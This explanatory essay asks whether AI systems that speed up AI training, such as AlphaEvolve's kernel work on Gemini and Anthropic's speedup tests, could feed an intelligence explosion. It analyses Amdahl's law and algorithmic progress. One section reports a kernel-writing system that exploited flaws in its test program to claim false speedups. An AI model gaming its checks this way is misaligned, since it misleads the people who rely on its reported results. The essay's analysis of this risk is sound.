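# Do AI-assisted speedups to AI training amount to a feedback loop toward an intelligence explosion?

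## The question, and what a reader needs to know about training

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use AI systems to speed up the training of new ones. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's paper *AlphaEvolve* introduced a coding system of the same name, which runs on the company's Gemini language models. The system had found a faster way to carry out one operation in Gemini's training, which cut the time needed to train later Gemini models by about 1 percent.

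Some researchers and executives see cases like this as the start of a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI development, which produces still better AI and speeds up the work again. An intelligence explosion is the extreme version, in which the loop sustains itself and carries AI far beyond human ability in a short time. A saving of 1 percent is a long way from that. To understand what would have to be true for one to lead to the other, a reader needs to know some basic facts about how developers train a large model and to distinguish several claims that are often given the same name.

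### How developers train a large model

A large language model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer feeds the model text and has it predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The computer measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The average error that remains is called the model's loss.

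Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying one large grid of numbers by another. Developers run it on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of small multiplications at once. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a pretraining run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip doing 400 trillion operations a second would take about 475 years, and 2,000 such chips would take 87 days if they shared the work perfectly. Training a leading model can thus occupy thousands of chips for months. Cutting the time by even 1 percent would save about 21 hours in this example, which is why companies pursue such small gains.

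After pretraining, developers train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a broken program. A checker scores each attempt, and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks run in software environments, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares to videogames for AI.

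Reinforcement learning uses the chips differently, because the model has to write out its attempts, token by token, before the checker can score them. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) documents the training of two Cantonese reasoning models. In the compute-heavy part of their reinforcement learning, writing attempts took 81 percent of a typical step's time for the smaller model and 87 percent for the larger. The project used 1,697 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on this stage and 327 on the other stages combined. By contrast, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning in a total of about 53,000. Both projects were small and started from an existing pretrained model, so neither shows how a leading company divides its computing time, but together they show that the value of speeding up one operation depends heavily on its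 share of the total time.

The final run is only part of the work of training a model. The Indic model's total leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations, which are runs that remove one ingredient to see what it contributed. At the big companies, this omitted work seems to use most of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI in 2024 used only 10 percent of its research computing power on final training runs. By that estimate, the other 90 percent was experimental compute, meaning computing power for research experiments and other training that never directly became a public product. Researchers usually try an idea on a toy model first and scale it up only if it works. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes much of the daily work as unglamorous,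 such as connecting layers of software, debugging, and adjusting a run's initial settings until the outcome looks solid.

### Kernels, speedups and effective compute

AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, which is a small program that carries out one computationally intensive operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. How fast the multiplication runs depends on how the kernel splits the matrices into pieces and moves those pieces through the chip's memory.

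Kernels are part of the training infrastructure, which also includes the chips, the scheduling of work across them, and the rest of the software used to train a model. An infrastructure speedup runs the same training computation in less time or on fewer chips, so it produces the same model, apart from differences caused by rounding errors.

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs a third as much computation triples algorithmic efficiency. They use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a simple yardstick. By their account, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the computation needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 times per year.

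Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the physical computation used in training, which puts better methods and bigger runs on a single scale. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of growth, including one that the algorithmic efficiency of pretraining triples every year and another that training computation grows four- to fivefold a year. If both held, effective compute would grow twelve- to fifteenfold a year, and a good part of that growth would come from more and better chips.

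Reports of faster training often don't separate the gains from newer hardware, better kernels and better methods. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 168 hours on 32 chips. Early in 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a chatbot of about the same ability in three hours on eight chips, according to Hindustan Times. That is a 224-fold drop in chip-hours, but the 2026 chips are far faster, and the total alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

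### Good's argument and its hidden assumption

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Good thought human survival depended on building one early. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

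The first part of this is close to true by definition, but "unquestionably" is too strong. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that design can be iterated, with each system building a successor that is better at building than it was. Even that does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine's successor is a 10 percent improvement, the next is a 5 percent improvement, and the gain keeps halving with each generation. Every generation is better than the one before and the process never stops, but the total gain stays below 22 percent.

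So Good's argument also requires each gain in ability to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses chess to illustrate how this could fail. If machine design had the diminishing returns found in chess, so that intelligence grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, it would rise only slightly faster than linearly. Nobody knows whether machine design is like chess in this way, but the post calls it very plausible. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, though an intelligence explosion is still possible.

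Good's argument begins with a machine that is already better than every human designer. The systems that speed up training today are well short of that, since people still choose the problems and judge the results. An argument that starts from AlphaEvolve therefore also has to show how AI would reach the level Good assumed.

### Four claims that often share a name

Much of the confusion comes from different uses of the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI, in a passage quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, already saw "early signs" of it in current systems. The two companies may be applying different definitions to the same facts. Ord uses the phrase for everything from people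 doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon die out. That broad sense is more useful because it doesn't assume an outcome.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in their title, but they find that writers have used the phrase inconsistently. They therefore focus their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration, one of four terms they define separately.

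The weakest claim is that there is a feedback loop, in which a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Most technologies have such loops (engineers design computers on computers), and AI has had them for years. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is a clear example. Few people dispute that a loop exists, but its existence doesn't show how strong it is.

AI research is fully automated when AI systems do all the work. Cunningham and colleagues use "R&D automatability" to mean that AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers, at the same cost. They add that research may be automatable long before anyone automates it, since slow adoption or regulation can keep people in their jobs. Automation also need not speed up progress. If AI systems replaced researchers one for one at equal cost while good ideas kept getting harder to find, progress at a fully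 automated laboratory could slow year after year.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps getting faster even if the number of people, the supply of chips and every other outside input stop growing. A company that adopts AI tools, doubles its pace and then stays at the new pace has made a large gain, but it doesn't meet this condition. Neither does a company whose progress accelerates only because it buys more chips every year. People can still be involved, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on adding more of them.

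Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion mathematically, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; a model that predicts it would stop matching reality at some earlier point. The term ordinarily means a self-sustaining acceleration that takes AI far past human ability in a short time. An acceleration that soon hits a ceiling would not qualify. Several recent models describe AI that needs less and less computation to run, so the same chips can run more artificial researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion and regards it as a kind of lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

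News coverage seldom distinguishes between feedback loops, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) moves from feedback loops to Good's explosion to "recursive self-improvement" in its first few sentences. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) has "intelligence explosion" in its headline, but the story is mostly about AI contributing to AI research and perhaps one day training its successor. Failing to distinguish these ideas makes evidence for a feedback loop look like evidence for an explosion.

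### The argument in six premises

With the terms separated, the route from a faster training run to an intelligence explosion looks like this:

1. AI systems speed up the training of AI systems.
2. The speedup yields more capable models, and not merely the same models sooner or at lower cost.
3. Developers and their AI systems can repeat such gains many times over.
4. Each round strengthens the next by enough to outrun the growing difficulty of further improvement.
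5. Neither the supply of computing power nor the time a training cycle takes blocks the process.
6. The parts of the work that still depend on people do not block it either.

The case from May 2025 bears directly on the first premise and little else. Good left the fourth premise unstated, and it separates progress that is merely faster from progress that sustains its own acceleration. The last two premises concern constraints that could slow the loop without necessarily stopping it. A loop that has to wait for chips or human decisions may still continue, but too slowly for anyone to call the result an explosion. A person can also accept the first three premises and expect very rapid progress, but reject the conclusion.

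Opinion in 2026 divides roughly along these lines. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in May that there was a more than 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation and does not extend to an explosion. Researchers at Forethought, which hosts Ord's paper, treat an explosion as a serious possibility, although Ord considers its most extreme mathematical form harder to reach than recent models suggest. Naam, a futurist and novelist, is sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expects AI to improve at a remarkable rate but judges the present loop far too weak to sustain itself.

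## What AI systems have done to speed up training

AlphaEvolve is still the clearest case of an AI system speeding up the training of a leading model, because Google DeepMind has described the method in detail and put the results to use. The system keeps a pool of programs, makes altered copies of the better ones, tests the copies, and repeats the process with those that do well. Computer scientists have used this kind of evolutionary search for decades, usually with handwritten rules for altering the programs, but AlphaEvolve uses language models to write the alterations.

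### How AlphaEvolve works

An engineer starts with a program that already does the job and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The program can be crude. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, require only that it compiles and solves the problem, even if it does so badly. The engineer also writes a scorer, which is a function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers, such as its running time. After that, the system repeats four steps on its own:

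1. It picks a program from its database, adds a few other earlier programs for inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt along with their scores.
2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit, usually as a list of passages to find and the new code to put in their place.
3. The scorer runs the edited program. It can begin with cheap tests and go on to expensive ones only if the program does well.
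4. The edited program goes into the database with its score, where it can become the parent of later programs.

The database keeps a variety of programs along with the best one, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful several edits later. The May 2025 version of the system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for large numbers of quick proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

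Language models often propose code that is wrong or slower than the original, and the scorer rejects it. The method therefore tolerates a high failure rate, but it works only on problems that a computer can grade. Google DeepMind acknowledges this limitation, which excludes any task that needs manual experiments.

For a feedback loop, it matters whether a better language model improves AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it did worse at a mathematical search problem when the researchers replaced its mixture of models with a single small one. So progress in Gemini can improve AlphaEvolve. But the loop depends on how much of that progress would reach the kernels used in training, which the experiment didn't measure.

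### A faster kernel for Gemini

The speedup in Gemini's training came from a better choice of tile size, the size of the pieces that one kernel cuts its matrices into. Small tiles make the chip spend too much time moving data, while large ones may not fit in its fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip, and the operations that run before and after the multiplication.

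Engineers had two ways to choose tile sizes. They could have a computer try many sizes for each shape, which interrupted research and had to be repeated whenever a shape changed. Or they could write a general rule that picks a good size for any shape, which required deep knowledge of the hardware.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to evolve such a rule for an important kernel in Gemini's training. The researchers collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and held back the rest to check that the winning rule also worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. The scorer timed each candidate rule on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. On average, the new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster than the rule experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent.

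AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, so the kernel still carried out the same multiplication. This makes the result an infrastructure speedup in the strict sense. The gain in Gemini's training came from the tiling, not from AlphaEvolve's better-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the previous best of 49.

The project also saved labour. Google DeepMind's announcement says the project cut weeks of expert work to days, while its white paper says the work previously took several months. People still chose the kernel and wrote the scorer, but they could get a good rule for a new chip much sooner. That saving may matter more than the 1 percent if kernel engineers are scarce, although the company does not estimate its effect on the pace of research.

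### Why 23 percent became 1 percent

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or about 81.3 percent, of its former time. That is a saving of 18.7 percent. If this saving shortened the whole training run by 1 percent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of the run:

0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053

The same number is the most that improving this kernel could cut from training time. If the kernel took no time at all, training would still take about 95 percent as long. On the 87-day run imagined in the previous section, that would save between four and five days.

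This estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded and the 23 percent is an average that may not weight each case by the time it takes in a real run. If "23 percent speedup" means 23 percent less time, the kernel's share is 4.3 percent. Other code probably handles most of the matrix multiplications, which would explain why both results may look low even though nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication.

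The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose a part of the work takes up a share *p* of the total time, and someone makes that part *s* times as fast. Then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. Speeding up a part that takes 5 percent of the time can make the whole at most about 1.05 times as fast, and speeding up a part that takes half the time can at most double the overall speed. Anthropic applies the same law to its own organisation, where the pace of the whole depends on the parts that have not sped up.

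Amdahl's law also shows where a large gain could come from. In the smaller of the two Cantonese models described earlier, writing out attempts took 81 percent of a typical reinforcement-learning step. Doubling the speed of that part alone would make the step about 1.7 times as fast, while doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 5 percent of the time would make it only about 1.03 times as fast.

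### Other results from production

Not all the other gains at Google in May 2025 concerned training. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve sped up one version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5 percent. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to others in the text. The work targeted a model that was already trained and running at scale to produce answers. Faster attention could also help a model write its attempts faster during reinforcement learning, but the reported figure doesn't measure that.

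AlphaEvolve also improved the software that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor capacity is still free, and the leftover capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines. If a job would use a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the score is:

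−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The last two terms lower the score least when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula gives higher scores to machines on which the job would use up both resources in proportion. Google DeepMind tested the formula in a simulator, then on recent workloads not used in the search, and then measured its effect across the company's machines, where it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. That is a lot of capacity at Google's size, but it is spread over everything the company does, and the figure doesn't show how much of it went to training AI.

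AlphaEvolve's first contribution to chip design was more modest. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, and Google's engineers adopted the change. The change was correct, but the chip would apparently have had it anyway, because other design software used later in the process independently found the same redundancy.

A year later, in May 2026, Google DeepMind published a report on AlphaEvolve's impact. By then the company was regularly using AlphaEvolve in designing the next generation of TPUs. It had also used the system to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its cache (a small, fast memory). This took two days, while a similar effort had previously taken people months. The report contains no new figure for Gemini's training.

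The payments company Klarna, an AlphaEvolve customer, used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, the type of neural network behind most language models. The model's quality also improved. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used AlphaEvolve to train and run models that predict the forces between atoms about four times as fast.

By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a whole training run requires changes to code that took up at least half the time, and a fourfold speedup requires changes to at least three quarters. AlphaEvolve must therefore have improved far more of the work in these two projects than it did in the Gemini case, or removed a very large bottleneck. The better quality at Klarna also suggests that some changes did more than make the same computation faster.

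Neither result shows that AlphaEvolve could double training speed at a leading AI company. The report doesn't describe the hardware, the starting code, or how much work engineers had already put into that code. Google also sells AlphaEvolve to businesses. Training for a bank's or a chemistry company's model may have had far more room for improvement than training for Gemini, which specialists had worked on for years.

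Other companies have similar tools. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that writes kernels for the various AI chips at Meta. In one case study, it combined a matrix multiplication with the operation that follows it, so that intermediate results could stay in the chip's fast memory. Engineers might have thought of the combination themselves, but finding the right tile sizes would have taken a lot of trial and error. The resulting kernels ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads, and development took hours instead of weeks. The speedups are for individual kernels, so the gain for a whole training run would again depend on how much of its time those kernels take up.

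### Results from tests

Speedups vary more in tests outside production, largely because the quality of the starting code varies. Matrix-multiplication kernels, which experts have already tuned heavily, are at one end of the range. *CUDA-L2* (2025) used a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write such kernels for Nvidia's A100 chip. Across 1,000 configurations, they were on average 22 percent faster than the standard multiplication function in PyTorch, a popular framework for training AI. The same kernels were only 11.4 percent faster than the strongest Nvidia library in the comparison, which tries several kernels and picks the fastest.

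Gains can be smaller still when another automated system has already worked on the problem. *Aster* (2026) optimised a kernel from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes. It started from the best program of an earlier 94-round search and reached a running time of 1,114 microseconds after 70 rounds. This was about 4 percent shorter than the 1,161 microseconds achieved by a system called TTT-Discover.

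Anthropic tests its own models and describes the results in system cards, which are documents released with new models that cover their abilities and risks. In one test, a model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing any correctness test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an average speedup of 69.61 times for its new model Claude Mythos 5. At that rate, a one-hour training job would finish in about 52 seconds. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours of work to reach a speedup of 4 times.

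The company also re-ran the test on older models, because it had found a bug. The test had been running on machines with different processors, so the measured speedup partly depended on which machine a model happened to get. The re-run used a single fixed configuration and averaged about 30 attempts per model:

| Model | Original speedup | Speedup in the re-run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
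| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.84× | 3.34× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.50× | 6.55× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.61× |

The trend is still upward after the correction, but the exact multiples are unreliable. *When AI builds itself* gives a third figure for Mythos Preview, about 52 times, on what appears to be the same test. Scores also depend on how much effort a model puts in. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7, and its records show that it typically stopped after one round of further optimisation, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's.

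Multiples can also exaggerate the difference between models. Claude Opus 4's speedup of 3.95 times removed 75 percent of the original training time, and a later model's speedup of 69.61 times removed 98.6 percent. Claude Opus 4 had thus eliminated most of the waste in the starting code. Later models removed much of what was left, which is a real increase in skill, but they would not have the same opportunity with a fully optimised program.

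Anthropic warns against reading these scores as speedups in real training, because the scores depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The company finds it more informative to compare models with each other, or with a person, on the same task. The test is therefore good evidence that AI systems have become very capable at a particular kind of engineering, but poor evidence of how much faster they could make the next Claude's training.

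A second test, in which the models optimise a kernel, shows this even more clearly. The best speedup from Claude Mythos 5 was 431 times. Anthropic equates a speedup of 200 times with eight hours of human work and 300 times with 40 hours. If one person can make a kernel 200 times as fast in a working day, nobody had seriously optimised it beforehand. One person could not get a similar speedup in a day on the kernels that train Gemini, where AlphaEvolve's 23 percent speedup was worth putting into production.

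By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running these tests on new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of the tests, so the scores no longer contributed significantly to Anthropic's risk assessment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.1 on a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model did markedly better than two earlier Claude models. METR gave no figure in its summary and thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for such tasks. The safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no comparable result.

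### When a speedup disappears on checking

All these systems search for whatever raises a score, so a mistake in the scoring program can make a system report a speedup that doesn't exist. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing kernels for Nvidia chips, and reported very large speedups. Outside programmers who checked the code found that some of the most dramatic speedups were not real. The system had exploited flaws in the program that tested its kernels, which credited them with work they had not properly done.

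Because of that failure, it matters how the other results were checked. The Gemini kernel result is well supported. AlphaEvolve could not alter the mathematics, the researchers timed the rule on real chips and on shapes outside the search, and the company then used it in training. For FlashAttention, AlphaEvolve edited the code and could have introduced errors, so Google DeepMind compared each edit with the original on random inputs and had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input. Klarna's result has much less public evidence behind it, although a company that trains the model and pays for the computing time would probably notice a false gain.

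The argument's first premise, that AI systems speed up the training of AI systems, is therefore true, and companies use some of these speedups in production. The largest speedups come from small test programs or from code with plenty of room for improvement. For a leading model's whole training run, the best-supported figure is still the 1 percent that Google DeepMind reported in May 2025.

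## How faster training differs from a better model

A faster kernel, like the one that cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, doesn't make a model more capable. To get a better model, a company has to use the saving for more training or better research. How much it gains depends on the kind of improvement it has made.

### Four kinds of gain

The simplest gain is to do the same computation faster. FlashAttention, the attention kernel described earlier, is one example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the advances that save time and energy without changing the number of operations.

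A developer can also find ways to reach the same result with less computation. One is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network within a steady range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that layer normalisation sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and that developers still often use it.

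Better data can improve a model even if the chips, the code and the amount of computation stay the same. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

Finally, some improvements make it possible to build models that could not have been built before on any budget. As networks grow and runs get longer, parameter updates can grow uncontrollably or shrink to nothing, and the chips can run out of memory. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, suggest that removing such obstacles was the main achievement of model research between 2019 and 2025. Without that work, much of the money spent on extra chips would have gone into failed runs.

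The categories of faster training and better models overlap. One way to sort a new method is to ask whether the old one could have reached the same result with more computation. If so, the new method is an efficiency gain. Otherwise, it has created a new ability. The answer can depend on the size of the computing budget.

An efficiency gain that grows with scale can in practice become a new ability, and the transformer may be an example. Before it was invented in 2017, leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both types and compared how much computation they needed to reach the same loss. The transformer was more efficient at every size they tested, needing about an eighth as much computation as the LSTM for an easy target and about a twenty-ninth for a harder one. They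 estimate that it would have needed about a seventy-seventh at the scale of training typical in 2017. If its lead keeps growing with scale, an LSTM would need more computation than anyone could obtain to reach some levels of ability, so in practice the transformer would make those levels possible.

Long texts are another borderline case. The original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but for all but fairly short texts it needed so much memory that the chips would have sat almost idle. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a 2019 change to the attention operation made longer texts practical but worsened results, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality.

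Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are harder to classify. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining to match the first reasoning model on three tests of science and mathematics. That makes reasoning look like an efficiency gain, but these models also use far more computation for each answer, which offsets some of the saving in training.

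### From saved time to capability

A company that saves 1 percent of a training run can release the same model slightly earlier, pay for fewer chip-hours, run more experiments, or train for longer. Training for longer is the most direct way to get a better model, and researchers can estimate how much better.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, which means each time compute grows about 2.7 times. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so the rule applies to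 effective compute as a whole:

gain in ECI = 6.5 × ln(new effective compute / old effective compute)

Suppose a run that used to take 100 hours now takes 99. A company that still uses all 100 hours can do 100/99, or about 1.01 times, as much training, and 6.5 × ln(100/99) is about 0.07 points. The same calculation for larger savings gives:

| Cut in training time | Training possible in the original time | Gain in ECI |
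|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.01× | 0.07 points |
| 14% | 1.17× | 1 point |
| 50% | 2× | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 10× | 15 points |

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. At that pace, the 0.07 points gained from a 1 percent saving equal less than two days of progress. A company would need about fifteen separate savings of that size to gain one point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

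The conversion is rough because the slope comes from comparing models that differ in more than training compute, and because a longer run needs more text or a larger model to make good use of the time. The conversion is probably more reliable for a faster kernel than for a new algorithm. A faster kernel works like a few extra chips, and the slope measures the effect of training compute. Applying the conversion to a new algorithm assumes that better methods and more compute are interchangeable, and there is evidence that they aren't.

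Some methods that save training compute can't produce a better model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with only 3 percent of its training compute, which looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But as Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), a developer can't use distillation to beat its best model with the same amount of training compute. The small model learns from the larger one, so somebody has to train the larger one first.

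The choice of scale also affects how fast progress looks. Each doubling of effective compute adds the same 4.5 points to the ECI, so if compute doubles at a steady rate, the ECI rises in a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, and on that scale each doubling multiplies capability by about 90. Ord describes the same problem in chess, where programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Because a curve that bends upward on one scale can be a straight line on another, its shape alone can't show that an explosion has begun.

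### How fast algorithms improve

The argument for a powerful feedback loop rests mostly on algorithmic efficiency and only a little on faster kernels. Algorithmic efficiency appears to have improved severalfold each year. If AI systems could take over the work of improving it and speed that work up, the gains would be far larger than 0.07 points.

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to results from more than 200 language models to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. They found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total. The 95 percent range is very wide, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

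The method assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given date, although some plainly have better ones. Ho now acknowledges this weakness. Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has argued that the true rate could therefore be much faster or slower than the estimate, perhaps as much as nine times slower.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the least training compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each of a range of benchmark scores. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

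Such extremes arise because each trend line is based on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month for a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 244 million.

Scher's figures also track catch-up rather than progress at the frontier. Catch-up is Scher's term for how quickly developers can reproduce an existing ability with few resources. Followers can distil a leading model or train on text it has written, and they already know that their goal is achievable. A commenter objected that newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. An intelligence explosion depends on how far better methods could improve the best models with the same amount of computation. This is harder to measure, because it requires estimating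 what an old method would have achieved with a computing budget that nobody gave it.

Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was that progress is about tenfold a year once training after pretraining is included, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 50-fold. Ho also gave a reason to doubt such numbers. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the newer one about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. Ho thinks the likely explanations are better data and methods that help more at larger scale.

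### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the first explanation by replacing the newer parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the replacements increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

The gains also didn't multiply. Together, the changes the researchers tested, including the switch from LSTMs, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Multiplying the gains from any list of improvements, whether people or AI systems found them, can overstate the total because some of their effects overlap.

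Even with generous allowances for changes they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models, far short of 22,000-fold. They concluded that most of the rest came from two changes that become more valuable as training budgets grow: the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. An influential 2020 study had led developers to favour size too heavily. This hurt larger runs more, so the biggest runs had the most to gain when another study corrected the mistake in 2022.

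Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 training budgets and estimate a gain of 352 times from the transformer, 3.7 times from the better balance, and 2.6 times from everything else they counted. Together, these multiply to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains become sums, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total.

This makes algorithmic progress hard to measure. A company might train a larger modern transformer every year without ever changing the design. Measured against an LSTM trained with the same amount of computation, its advantage would grow by 63 percent a year, because transformers gain more from added computation than LSTMs do. Measured against a simpler transformer, its advantage would stay at a factor of two, and measured progress would be zero. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from buying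 more chips rather than from new ideas.

If so, AI systems that replaced human researchers might not keep up the historical rate without more computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute (*T*) multiplied by either *T* or the quality of the algorithms (*A*), whichever is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, adds nothing unless *T* also grows.

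A faster kernel would still help in this scenario, because it allows more training on the same chips. Once *A* exceeds *T*, capability equals *T* squared, so 1 percent more training raises capability by about 2 percent. Dependence on scale makes a pure speedup more valuable and a large number of new algorithms less valuable.

The evidence for scale-dependence is suggestive, but it comes from very small models. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 depend on the trends continuing as computation grows more than 10,000-fold. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. Ho takes the argument seriously but notes that models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

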